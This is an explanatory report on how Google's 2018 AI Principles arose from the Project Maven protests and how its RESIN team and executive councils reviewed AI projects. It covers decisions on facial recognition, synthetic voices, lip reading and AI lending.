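# Google's AI Principles reviews and the restructuring of its responsible innovation team

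## Project Maven, the 2018 AI Principles and the new review team

In June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, a short set of rules for its own work on artificial intelligence. That year it also founded a central team, Responsible Innovation (RESIN), to assess projects against the rules before release. RESIN ran these AI Principles reviews until January 2024, when Google broke up the team. Google DeepMind, the laboratory formed in 2023 that builds the Gemini models, has its own review council. In February 2025 Google rewrote the principles. This report covers who at Google could stop an AI launch and what happened when someone tried.

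### Project Maven

The principles followed a dispute over a military contract. In September 2017 Google agreed to supply AI tools for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. The technology site Gizmodo revealed the agreement in March 2018, according to Fortune (2018). The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had tried to keep it quiet by working through a contractor in Virginia, ECS Federal. Executives played down the deal as worth only $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Google said publicly that the technology was for "non-offensive uses only", as quoted by Global News.

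Many employees did not accept that. A letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, opened with the statement that Google "should not be in the business of war". By early April it had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers, according to *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018). The article also noted that the Pentagon could use such video analysis to improve the targeting of drone strikes. The signatories wanted Pichai to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

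The count later passed 4,000, and at least a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would not seek a follow-on contract. According to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), Greene said the contract had always been for 18 months and would run out in March 2019. The protesters had asked Google to cancel it, not let it expire. Greene's division was meanwhile bidding for a much larger Pentagon cloud contract.

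Employees put pressure on Google over the Maven contract, though they had no formal say in it, and the executive whose division held the contract made the decision. No ethics reviewer was involved. Such pressure later became harder to repeat. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the company afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

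### The text of June 2018

Pichai published the principles on 7 June, six days after Greene's announcement. The protest probably determined when Google released a draft that already existed. The company's profile of the team's founder, Google's *Jen Gennai*, dates the writing to 2017, when Gennai and a group of experts drafted the principles together, before Maven became public. Google also held confidential sessions in ten countries to gather views on early versions. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019) instead described the principles as simply the product of the protest. The protest may also have shaped what the text said about weapons, but Google has not published the drafts that would show this.

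Google set out seven objectives. AI, it wrote, should:

1. be socially beneficial;
2. avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, particularly over characteristics such as race, gender, income or political belief;
3. be built and tested for safety, with monitoring after release where appropriate;
4. be accountable to people, who should have ways to give feedback, get explanations and appeal;
5. incorporate privacy design principles, including notice and consent;
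6. uphold high standards of scientific excellence;
7. be made available for uses that fit the other principles.

A second list named four classes of application that Google would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause overall harm or are likely to;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly help others to do so;
- surveillance tools that breach "internationally accepted norms";
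- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with "widely accepted principles" of human rights and international law.

Google added that it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Much of the wording in the principles required judgement, although Pichai's post described them as "concrete standards". Under the first objective, Google would proceed with a project where the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". To apply that test, a reviewer had to decide which risks were foreseeable, weigh each risk and benefit, and judge how large a margin was substantial. Google supplied no scale for these decisions, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same project.

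The second list is less firm than it looks. Its first class, overall harm, had an exception that let Google proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". This repeats the balancing test from the first objective, even though the list is presented as things Google would refuse to do. The weapons clause is closer to a real prohibition, but it depends on the words "principal purpose or implementation". Maven's software picked out objects in drone video. Its principal purpose was arguably to save analysts' time, and Google had already called the use non-offensive. An opponent would reply that finding a target directly helps someone to strike it. The clause supports either interpretation, so the outcome would depend on who applied it.

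The seventh objective gave reviewers four factors to weigh: a technology's main purpose and how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful use, whether it was unique or widely available, the scale of its effects, and whether Google was offering a general-purpose tool or building a custom one. These factors are sensible, but they also gave product teams grounds to defend their projects, because a general-purpose tool that competitors already sell seems less risky on two of the four, however customers use it.

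The June text named no reviewer or procedure and attached no consequence to a breach, and critics noticed immediately. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, liked much of the text and suggested that other companies adopt similar guidelines. But its *How Good Are Google's New AI Ethics Principles* (2018) complained that Google had not committed itself to independent review, which left the public relying on "the company's internal, secret processes". EFF also pointed out that lawyers and governments had not settled how international law applies to many uses of AI, so a promise to respect widely accepted principles could avoid the hard cases. On surveillance, it asked whether "norms" meant human-rights standards or what most governments already do, which is to spy on other countries' citizens. *Google*, by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, welcomed the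 effort but found the approach to ruled-out applications ill-defined. BloombergQuint's *What Google's AI Principles Left Out* (2018) put the objection most plainly, asking who would decide whether Google had kept its commitments.

### Jen Gennai's team and Kent Walker

Google responded by creating its own team, Responsible Innovation. Jen Gennai founded it in 2018 and became its director. She came from trust and safety, the department that fights abuse of Google's services, where she had led user research and set up a group that tested products for fairness. According to Stanford Law School, her work on algorithmic fairness at Google began in 2014. Her background was in examining products for harm to their users, which is a different problem from reviewing military contracts.

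Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer and head of global affairs, introduced the arrangement to the public in a December 2018 company post. His division covered law, compliance, public policy and lobbying, so the executive explaining the ethics reviews was also responsible for the company's legal risk and its dealings with governments. Walker described a responsible innovation team that made the initial assessments, with senior experts and a council of senior executives above it for harder cases. The team drew on social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, user researchers and lawyers, some of them part-time. By then Google had completed more than 100 reviews. Walker called the principles "intentionally high-level", to allow flexibility as technology and circumstances changed. That describes the text more accurately than "concrete standards", the phrase Google used in June.

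### What a launch is, and what can hold one up

Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* defines a launch as any new code that makes an externally visible change to an application. By that definition, Google sometimes performed up to 70 launches a week. Many launches reach a small share of users first and then expand to more. Before a launch goes out, various specialists may want to review it, including lawyers, privacy staff, marketing staff and engineers who check that the service won't collapse under load. Each review takes the product team's time, usually when the team has the least to spare.

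A review can be binding or advisory. A binding review, or launch gate, blocks a product's release until a particular person approves it. An advisory review leaves the decision with the product team, which can release the product even if it agrees with all of the reviewer's concerns.

Google's privacy review is an example of a gate. The accounting firm EY (2022), in its assessment of the company's privacy programme for 2016 to 2018, described a procedure in which a product team had to complete a privacy design document before launching anything that Google defined as privacy-impacting. The document set out what data the product would collect, how Google would use them, who would receive them and what controls would protect them. A privacy reviewer examined it before the product could be approved for launch. One reason for this rigour was a settlement that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed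 after complaints about Buzz, a Google social network. It required a privacy programme and an independent assessment every two years for 20 years. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn's summary, *FTC Announces Settlement with Google over Buzz Social Network Privacy Concerns*, no earlier FTC settlement had required such a comprehensive programme. A manager who let a product skip the privacy review therefore risked trouble with a regulator, whereas nobody outside Google could enforce the AI Principles in that way.

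Google's reliability checks show that one team can both advise product teams and approve their launches. From 2004 Google employed a small group of launch coordination engineers, who taught product teams how to release software safely and also signed off on launches. They learned that engineers tend to sidestep a process they find too burdensome, especially under deadline. So they trimmed their checklist, at one time required a vice president's approval for each new question, and gave low-risk launches an almost trivial version. Ideally, they wanted to be able to justify every question by pointing to an earlier launch disaster. Ethics reviewers would find this harder, because the harm at issue may never have happened before, and it is much easier to show that a server will crash than that a chatbot will mislead people.

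Google's own descriptions don't settle whether an AI Principles review was a binding decision or advice. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) says that RESIN handled the daily assessments and developed standards and precedents, but it credits the senior experts with "authority to make product or technology launch decisions". (They may have held that authority anyway, through their ordinary jobs.) Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) places the reviews within a larger pre-launch process, beside safety testing and the privacy and security reviews, and says that they offered "tailored guidance" on applying the principles. A review can be compulsory even if its advice is not binding, and if a reviewer can only take an objection to a more senior person, that person holds the power to refuse a project.

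### The outside council of 2019

For a few days in spring 2019, it looked as though people from outside Google would have some part in this. On 26 March, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members of an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. They were to meet four times that year to consider difficult cases such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

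According to MIT Technology Review, Walker said when announcing the council that it would have no veto, but argued that its reports would still "help keep us honest". Under the distinction between gates and advice, the council would have provided only fairly limited advice. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change the course of research or product development.

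Critics objected to the appointment of Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company, to the council so soon after Maven. They objected much more strongly to Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on LGBT people and immigrants. Nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition for James's removal, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Another member declined the invitation within the week, Time reported. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the council before it had met. The company later conceded that it had not consulted enough on what expertise the council needed, what its role was, or how Google would take its views into account.

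Google had announced an advisory body without working out what would happen to its advice. Several of the experts whom MIT Technology Review asked for comment raised the same point. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness was the most direct, saying that any such group needs "authority to say no to projects".

Google did not replace the council, though it promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions" and later engaged external experts for some human rights assessments. The Star's *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* (2019), published four days after the council was dissolved, referred to a board inside the company. Review stayed wholly internal, with employees making the assessments and executives settling the hardest cases.

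## How a project went through an AI Principles review

Google's one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, divides a review into four steps: intake, analysis, decision and adjustment. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) describes the steps most fully, but puts adjustment before the decision. The few employees who have talked about reviews make the process sound less orderly.

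### The four steps

Any Google employee could request a review of a product, research paper, partnership or other idea, and a team with a smaller question could bring it to office hours instead. RESIN also searched planned research and customer deals for projects risky enough to need a review. By 2022, requests came mainly through an internal website that also held guidance and past cases, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). The reviewers began by identifying which principles applied to the project.

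An anonymous former employee gave a rougher account of intake in Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*. Submissions went into Case Assessment and Operation Sync, or "CHAOS", a Google form with no ticketing or alerts. Staff read them and shared them out among reviewers. A review had no deadline unless someone mentioned that the product was about to launch, so a case could sit with a person who was out of the office. The former employee also complained that many reviewers had no technical background. Google had partly intended the mix of backgrounds, since it wanted ethicists and human rights specialists on the team, but a reviewer who doesn't understand a model has to rely on what its developers say about it. Google replied that the account was one former employee's view and misrepresented how it launches AI products.

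In the analysis, reviewers estimated the scale and scope of the project's benefits and harms. They looked up similar past cases and consulted Google's experts on privacy, security and fairness, as well as employee groups for communities underrepresented in the industry. Their outside references included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Freedom House's ratings of political freedom and Transparency International's corruption index. The country ratings were more useful for deciding whether to sell a system to a particular foreign customer than for reviewing a photo app. By the end of this step, the reviewers had a list of problems for the project team to solve.

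Reviewers and the project team worked out adjustments together, over several rounds if necessary. The reviewers might recommend a test for unfair bias or bring in an outside human rights expert, and the team changed its design in response. Senior managers approved the agreed changes, which then became part of the product's development plan. Some changes were modest. Google reported in December 2018 that a team working on visual speech recognition (lip-reading by computer) had to explain the technology's benefits as an aid for users and the model's limitations, to reduce the scope for misuse.

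In the 2020 version, the last step was the decision. Google's 2022 post *An update on our work in responsible innovation* lists three possible results: approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, and non-approval. A team could get approval first and meet the conditions afterwards, so the adjustment and decision steps must often have overlapped. If a case might affect several products, the reviewers passed it to the executive council, which made the final decision.

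Google consistently said that the council could stop a project, but its accounts of whether the reviewers below it could do so varied. In the one-page summary, reviewers decide whether to "pursue or not pursue" an application. The 2020 update mentions stopping a project only as an option for the council. The 2022 progress update describes the reviewers' output as "launch guidance", which could mean approval, approval with recommendations or "more holistic rework". That list doesn't include outright refusal, although the company post of the same year does. Telling a team to rework its product in effect delays the launch, but the documents don't explain what would have happened if the team had launched anyway.

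### Precedents

A decision could become a precedent for later ones, and Google compared the method to case law. RESIN kept a library of past cases, looked for patterns in them and tried to keep decisions consistent across the company.

Text-to-speech is the clearest example of a review decision leading to a general policy. In 2019 Google described its review of a research paper on a system that, after training once on a large amount of speech, could adapt to a new voice with much less. Reviewers worried that people could use it to impersonate others. They let the researchers publish because a convincing imitation required better recordings than someone could collect from the internet, and because listeners could still tell the copy from the original speaker. However, Google decided not to release the models or the code for building them from arbitrary recordings. After several text-to-speech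 reviews had reached the executive council, the council set a company-wide policy against open-sourcing such models, so reviewers no longer had to debate the question in each case.

Google's library of cases only partly resembles case law. Courts publish their judgments, so a losing party can check whether a judge treated like cases alike, and can appeal. Google kept its library internal and published a handful of cases it chose. The library also included imaginary future cases, on subjects such as deepfakes and genome datasets, which employees on a six-month ethics fellowship wrote and reviewers consulted alongside the real ones. These aren't precedents in the ordinary sense, though they are a sensible way to prepare for technology that doesn't exist yet.

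There is also some evidence that reviews were inconsistent. In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), former Google researcher Alex Hanna called the company's review of research papers "arbitrary" because a paper's reception depended so heavily on the reviewer. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) stated that the company had revised its research review to make it more consistent and transparent, but when Tech Brew asked in 2022, Google declined to say whether it had changed anything. Hanna's complaint was about papers, and product reviews may have been more consistent.

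### The three tiers and the executive council

The three tiers that Walker announced in December 2018 were, from the bottom up, RESIN, the senior experts and the executive council. Google later said that RESIN started with half a dozen full-time employees. The senior experts came from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, and advised case by case.

By 2021 Google described the tiers differently. The first tier was now the product teams, with their own specialists in privacy, user experience and trust and safety, so the people who worked on a product were the first to review it. RESIN had moved to the second tier, alongside review committees for particular divisions. Google no longer listed the senior experts as a separate group. More people were involved than before, hundreds by Google's count.

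The council, officially called the Advanced Technology Review Council, was made up of senior product, research and business executives who served in rotation. (Google dissolved an outside council with a similar name in 2019.) It handled cases that other reviewers had escalated, the most complex cases, and those likely to set a precedent. It also made policies that covered several product areas. In 2018, for example, it endorsed a Google Cloud proposal to withhold general-purpose facial recognition.

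Sending cases that affect several products to such a council makes good administrative sense. A reviewer who has studied one application shouldn't set the rules for ten others, whose managers would probably ignore those rules. But the technologies used most widely inside Google also tend to be the most valuable. A language model that could go into search, email and phones would affect almost every product area, so the rule would move its review from the ethicists to executives with businesses to run. Those executives had far more authority than RESIN to refuse the model, but they also had more reason to approve it.

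### Separate reviews for Cloud, health and hardware

Some divisions set up their own reviews. Google Cloud, which had held the Maven contract, went furthest, with one committee for products and another for deals. The product committee assessed the opportunities and harms of AI products that Cloud was developing under each principle, discussed them in a live meeting and produced a plan for bringing the product into line with the principles. RESIN reviewers took part to keep Cloud's decisions consistent with those elsewhere at Google.

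The deal committee handled customers' requests for custom AI systems early in the negotiations. In 2021 it had four members, all senior executives from different parts of the business, and all four had to agree on a decision. If they could not agree, they escalated the case. One executive could therefore prevent the committee from approving a deal, which is the most explicit veto in any of Google's descriptions of its reviews. It was also easier to use than a veto over a consumer product would have been, because the committee knew who the customer was and what they wanted, and Google had usually built nothing yet.

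Outside reporting confirms that panels of this kind used their power. Claims Journal (2021) carried a report on previously undisclosed vetoes at several large technology companies. Tracy Pizzo Frey, Google Cloud's managing director for responsible AI, gave an interview for the report. She sat on two of Cloud's ethics committees and said the job was to "maximize opportunities and minimize harms".

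Google created a Health Ethics Committee in 2020 for medical products and research, with members from bioethics, clinical medicine, law, privacy, compliance and business. A year later, Google's bioethics staff added an informal forum, the Health Ethics Cafe, where anyone in the company could raise a question at any stage of a project. The hardest questions went to the committee. The 2021 update already listed a review body in Google's hardware division, and in 2022 the company announced a dedicated AI Principles review for consumer hardware.

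### How reviewers measured risk

In 2022 RESIN adopted an updated method for assessing risk. Google defined risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. By this formula, a fault in one product that does 100 units of harm to one user in a million is as great a risk as a fault in another that does one unit of harm to 100 users in a million. Many people would still worry more about the first fault if it could injure someone and the second was merely annoying, so reviewers also needed to use judgement. They also needed a way to quantify harms such as an insulting stereotype, and Google's explanation gives no scale for that.

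Reviewers began with the inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards. For a chatbot with a filter against dangerous advice, this would be the risk with the filter switched off. Google used inherent risk to decide which projects deserved the most attention. Reviewers then matched the risks to possible safeguards. To help them notice harms, RESIN had a classification of the ways algorithms can hurt people, which drew on academic research, reports by governments and charities, and hundreds of the team's own analyses.

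Reviewers also had to count the harm of not launching. Google gave the example of software that helps doctors diagnose disease. It may be less accurate for some groups of patients, but if Google withholds it, other patients may go without a correct diagnosis. A review that ignored this harm would be biased towards refusal. But product teams can easily argue that not launching would be harmful, because they usually know their product's benefits better than the reviewers do and have every reason to describe them generously, while many of the harms of launching are speculative until after release.

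One aim of the update was to develop clearer standards of acceptable risk. Google's explanation of the method does not include a level of risk at which a launch should stop, so reviewers could use the method to judge which of two projects was more dangerous and still not know whether to block either.

The method took some of its practices from enterprise risk management, which companies use to track threats to their own business, and RESIN had just moved into Google's compliance office. The former employee who spoke to Fox Business said that, as a result, the assessment shifted from how a model might affect users to "what is the business risk on us". The 2022 method as written doesn't support this, since reviewers were supposed to put the effects on people and their environment first, but the employee was talking about practice, which may have been different.

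### The surveillance test

The 2018 principles ruled out surveillance tools that violate "internationally accepted norms", and EFF asked at the time what those norms were. Four years later Google had a partial answer, based on a survey of existing ethical standards by its human rights team and Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit that advises companies. Google concluded that any acceptable use of surveillance technology must at least satisfy four human rights tests: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. The surveillance must serve a proper aim, have a basis in law, be necessary for that aim and intrude no further than the aim justifies. These tests are stricter than common government practice.

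RESIN piloted a review procedure on this basis, with three steps:

1. **End use.** Reviewers asked whether the surveillance was targeted, mass or indiscriminate, whether it took place at home, at work or in public, and what it recorded.
2. **User.** They considered who would operate the technology: a government, another public body, a company or an individual. Circumstances mattered here, so contact tracing by a government might be acceptable in a pandemic and not in normal times.
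3. **Mitigations.** They looked for safeguards, such as a contract that required the customer to blur faces, training for the people who would interpret the results, or regular checks for misuse after the sale.

Google admitted that countries disagree about what counts as surveillance, that norms change quickly and that governments sometimes look to companies for precedents. The last point makes the test partly circular, because Google could help create the norms by which it judged itself. The procedure also favoured approval. It was meant to enforce a ban, but the final step was to consider how to make a use safer, and a reviewer who wanted to reject the use would have had to rely on the four human rights tests.

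Google's published example, Dynamic World, was an easy case. It is a dataset that uses satellite images to map land cover, such as forest and cropland, in near real time. Satellite monitoring can raise surveillance concerns, but mapping vegetation is much less intrusive than tracking individuals. The reviewers and the project team designed several safeguards, with advice from BSR and the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation. Google then released the dataset, the model and the data used to train and test it.

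### A review from start to finish

One of the three case studies in the 2022 progress update, on the Translated Wikipedia Biographies dataset, shows the steps of a review in order. Google's translation researchers were trying to reduce gender errors. Spanish speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, so a Spanish sentence about a scientist may contain no word for "he" or "she", but the English translation needs one. Software that translates one sentence at a time has to guess, even if an earlier sentence made the person's gender clear. The researchers had built a model that took the surrounding sentences into account, and they needed a dataset to measure whether it made fewer mistakes.

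The researchers applied for an AI Principles review themselves and also asked for fairness testing. The relevant principle was the second, on unfair bias. Reviewers and testers first examined the choice of source. The researchers had picked Wikipedia biographies because these are well written, cover people from many places, run to several sentences and refer to their subjects in the third person, with plenty of pronouns. The reviewers and testers then examined the gender balance. The researchers had aimed for equal numbers of men and women, but Wikipedia had fewer biographies of non-binary people. The researchers had also included articles about groups, which take "it" or "they" in English. Finally, the reviewers looked at the range of names, which came from people in 90 countries.

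The reviewers recommended, based on the fourth principle, accountability to people, that the researchers publish a data card, a structured document that explains how a dataset was made and tested. The researchers decided to release the dataset publicly, citing the sixth principle, on scientific standards. Using the dataset, they found that models with access to context made 67% fewer gender errors than models that translated sentence by sentence. They also made clear that the dataset addressed one specific problem, not every difficulty in machine translation.

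The review produced a useful document and was easy for everyone involved. The team had volunteered, its project was intended to reduce bias, and no product launch depended on the result. The reviewers only "recommended" the data card. In another case, they "required" one for a dataset of 100,000 images of people that researchers wanted to publish. The images were labeled with perceived gender and age range, and these labels were sensitive but could help others detect bias. These researchers also had little reason to resist, so neither case shows how much force a reviewer's requirement had with a team that wanted to ignore it.

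### How many reviews Google carried out

Google published counts for some periods, mostly in round terms.

| Period | Number of reviews | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June to December 2018 | More than 100 | Google, December 2018 |
| First year, to mid-2019 | "Hundreds" of projects | Google, 2019 |
| Mid-2019 to 2020 | "Hundreds" of projects | Google, 2020 |
| 2022 | "Hundreds" | Google, 2022 |
| 2023 | More than 500 | Google, 2023 |

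Google also stated that the 2023 figure was more than double the previous year's. If the 2023 total was close to 500, reviewers handled no more than about 250 cases in 2022, or roughly five a week. That is hard to reconcile with the "thousands" of reviews since 2019 that Google mentioned in its 2022 post. The larger figure may include informal consultations or reviews run by individual divisions, but Google didn't explain it.

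A single project could go through several reviews. LaMDA, an experimental language model for conversation, had gone through eleven by late 2022. In 2022, most cases were approved to launch as long as the team followed the reviewers' suggestions. Google did not say how many refusals any of its review totals included.

### Whether a team could skip the review

At five cases a week, the central reviewers can't have examined everything Google did with AI, and for most of the period Google did not claim that they had. The one-page summary says that any team "can request" advice. In 2021 Google "encouraged" employees to apply for a review, and the 2022 post says that a team "can request" one before launch. The 2021 progress update says that the company's Privacy Advisory Council "reviews all projects", whereas employees are "encouraged to engage" with the AI Principles review. Google's public web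 page, *AI Governance reviews and operations*, might have given readers a different impression, since it describes a central team dedicated to ethical reviews of new AI "before launch" and does not mention that teams could choose whether to request one.

In December 2018, just as Walker introduced the review structure, a Google spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that Project Dragonfly, a censored search product for China, had not gone through it. Executives had reportedly also kept legal and security staff out of the discussions. Dragonfly was among the most disputed projects in the company, and the human rights clause of the principles could easily have applied to it, though Google could have answered that the project was a search product that predated the new process.

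The process was never wholly voluntary. RESIN could flag risky projects in the pipeline for formal review, and Cloud ran its own reviews of products and deals. In 2021 the executive council considered large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It decided that research could continue cautiously but that no such model should launch "without a full AI Principles review", which made the review compulsory for those products, at least on paper.

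In *Responsible AI*, a company post from January 2023, Croak and Gennai (2023), the executives in charge of Google's responsible AI research and of RESIN, argued that nobody could apply principles to an emerging technology without a strong governance structure. Three months later, *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg article republished by Insurance Journal, reported that, according to two employees, ethics reviews of products and features were "almost entirely voluntary", except for research papers and Cloud's process. The article added that RESIN had to conduct a "sensitive topics" review of AI research in areas such as biometrics, identity and children. The former employee quoted by Fox Business likewise said there was no "forcing function" and that teams could refuse when reviewers asked them to have their products tested.

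At the end of the year, Google seemed to say the opposite. "We conduct AI Principles reviews for all generative AI projects," it wrote in its 2023 progress update. It said it gave particular attention to fields such as health, finance, employment, surveillance and government.

Most of this can be reconciled. In April the employees meant AI products of every kind, including ordinary features such as recommendations and photo editing, while in December Google meant only generative AI. Reviews of generative AI may also have become routine between April and December, which would fit the doubling of the count. The reviews may have become less thorough too. Google wrote that, to cope with the numbers, a company-wide process now checked early product designs against laws, standards and the AI Principles, and that general risk-management tools supported "first-line reviews" of AI issues. If Google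 counted such checks as AI Principles reviews, it could cover every generative AI project without giving each one the scrutiny that the researchers with the Wikipedia dataset received.

The council's 2021 ruling on language models is harder to reconcile with the employees' list of exceptions, which should have included it if it was still in force in April 2023. The employees may have left it out, or staff outside the review team may not have known about it. Most likely, review was optional for most AI work, compulsory in a few areas from early on, and standard for generative AI by the end of 2023.

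Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes launch requirements for models and applications, and says that executives examine the test results and remaining risks "before making a launch decision". It no longer describes a review that teams can request.

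## What the reviews blocked, delayed and allowed before ChatGPT

Google never published a list of the projects its reviewers refused. In December 2018 it reported that most cases so far had complied with the principles and that it was holding back "a small number of product use-cases". Perhaps fifteen decisions from the next four years are public in enough detail to examine. That period ended in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and Google came under much more pressure to launch.

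### Facial recognition

Customers in several industries had asked Google Cloud for facial recognition. A general-purpose service would have let them send pictures to Google through a software interface (API) and learn who was in them. Google was concerned that the service could be abused. Cloud's product reviewers proposed withholding it. The executive council agreed and advised Cloud to build narrower products. In December 2018 Walker announced that Cloud would not offer such an API "before working through important technology and policy questions".

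Technically, this was a postponement. Google did not list the questions or explain what would count as an answer, so it could have reopened the matter at any time. Even so, Google cited the postponement in its 2021 progress update as one of its tough decisions.

Google made this decision when Amazon was already selling facial recognition to customers that included US police. Walker wrote that Google was acting "unlike some other companies", which Magzter took as a jab at Amazon. The refusal had advantages for Google, which had no existing service to withdraw and whose staff had revolted over Maven that spring. SC Media's *Google commits to not selling general purpose facial recognition product* reported that rights activists also praised the announcement, one of them calling it "a strong first step".

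Bryson (2019), a member of Google's short-lived external council, wrote that the council had planned to spend its whole first meeting stress-testing a proposed Google policy on face recognition, but the meeting never took place.

Google Cloud then developed the kind of narrow product that the executives had recommended, a Celebrity Recognition API for media companies that wanted to search their film and video libraries for famous people. Google paid BSR, the non-profit that later advised it on surveillance, to assess the API's effects on human rights while the product was still in development. BSR kept editorial control of its report.

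BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) identified several problems. "Celebrity" has no agreed definition, so a database might include children or people who never sought attention. An actor's consent might be hard to trace through several companies' records. Famous people also face harassment on a scale that most private individuals never do, and labelled images could make it easier to produce fake or hateful material about them. The risk also depended on the footage, since studio films are fairly harmless but closed-circuit television is not.

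Google accepted four main restrictions:

- Customers had to work in entertainment, media or sport, declare an allowed use and get Google's approval.
- They could use the service only on professionally filmed material that they owned or had permission to use.
- The database would include only people whose main profession involved voluntarily being the subject of media attention.
- Celebrities could ask Google to remove them.

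Customers could not add names, even for private use, so a broadcaster could not turn the product into a general face-search tool. Google Cloud said BSR played an essential role in shaping the API and related policies. The executive council approved the product before release.

The restrictions depended heavily on customers' honesty, since Google could see little of what they did with the service. BSR therefore recommended regular discussions with customers to uncover misuse. Its summary lists Google's commitments on the four restrictions but none on these discussions. BSR did not examine the API's performance data, which Google tested separately. BSR also warned that governments might ask media companies to remove footage of politically active celebrities once they learned the companies could find it, which none of the restrictions would prevent.

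The 2018 decision covered what Google sold through Cloud but did not apply to its own devices. Nest Hub Max, a smart display for the home, got Face Match, a feature that recognises household members and shows each their own calendar and settings. The main concerns were intrusion and unequal accuracy. According to Google, the team kept the feature off by default, did the matching on the device after setup and tested the model repeatedly for gender and skin-tone bias. Google did not say who approved the feature.

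### Lip reading and synthetic voices

Google did not name the lip-reading project whose researchers had to explain its benefits and limits. The best match is a system that researchers at DeepMind and Google presented in July 2018, a month after Google published the principles.

*Large-Scale Visual Speech Recognition* (Shillingford, Assael and colleagues, 2018) describes a lip-reading system trained on 3,886 hours of YouTube clips of people talking. A neural network predicted speech sounds from lip movements, and a second component turned the sounds into words. The system got 40.9% of words wrong, while professional lip-readers, given some extra context, got 86.4% wrong on the same clips. Someone could use a better version to follow conversations on silent video without the speakers' knowledge.

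The paper's introduction contains both things that Google said it had asked for. The researchers said they wanted to help people with speech impairments, and medical experts contributed an appendix. Metz also reported this purpose in *Efforts to acknowledge the risks of new AI technology*. The researchers added that the model worked well only on high-quality video of a person fairly close to the camera and facing it. Much security-camera footage would not meet those conditions.

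If this was the project, the review probably changed how the system was described more than the system itself. The researchers had an engineering reason to discard clips of faces turned more than 30 degrees away, because models trained on such clips perform worse. Another team could later train a model on side views. Vice's *Tech Companies Are Training AI to Read Your Lips* found that scientists working for or affiliated with Google were still researching the technology, and listed surveillance among its possible commercial uses.

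The reviewers were stricter about synthetic voices. They withheld the code and models behind the paper on imitating new voices, but Google's *Putting our AI Principles into practice* (2020), a presentation for a Japanese ministry, described the paper itself as publishable "with cautionary language". A group of senior technical and business leaders then considered whether Google could put such technology into its products, since the answer would affect many of them.

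According to Google, these leaders weighed better interfaces and accessibility against impersonation, manipulated media and defamation. They approved the technology for products on condition that users consented and that devices had privacy and security protections. They refused to open-source the models because each barrier makes misuse harder. Anyone with a copy of a model could remove the controls that make it harder to fake a voice through a Google product, and Google couldn't take the copy back.

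This refusal was sensible and also convenient for Google, which could keep selling speech services. Companies often keep valuable models from competitors anyway. Outside researchers were hurt most, since they could not study the models directly. Microsoft faced a harder decision of this kind with Custom Neural Voice, a commercial product that imitates a person's voice from a short sample. Claims Journal reported that Microsoft's reviewers debated for more than two years before the full release in February 2021, which included checks that the person had consented.

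Google's reviewers handled research on deepfake detectors similarly. In 2020 researchers from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, found five kinds of attack that could fool software for spotting faked images. Publishing the attacks might teach forgers to avoid detection, but it would also help others build better detectors. The review team approved the paper and withheld the model.

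A separate dispute over research papers led to the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who together led Google's Ethical AI research team. It concerned Google Research's internal approval of publications, which is distinct from the AI Principles review, although RESIN also reviewed some research on sensitive subjects. In late 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. She says Google then fired her, while Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the company had accepted her resignation. Dean also said the paper had ignored relevant work and had arrived too late for proper review. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns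 about discrimination and about Gebru's dismissal. In its 2021 progress update, Google mentions only that "a prominent researcher left", after which the company appointed HR specialists to examine sensitive exits.

### Lending, emotions and other Cloud projects

The most detailed account of a refusal concerns a financial firm that wanted Google Cloud's help in September 2020 with using AI to decide whom to lend to. Cloud turned the firm down after weeks of discussion, according to Reuters' *Money, mimicry and mind control* (2021). The full Reuters report, carried by Claims Journal, said Cloud expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a share of it. But its deal committee, known internally as Lemonaid, voted unanimously against the project in October. The system would have had to learn from past lending, so it risked repeating past discrimination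 against people of colour and other marginalised groups.

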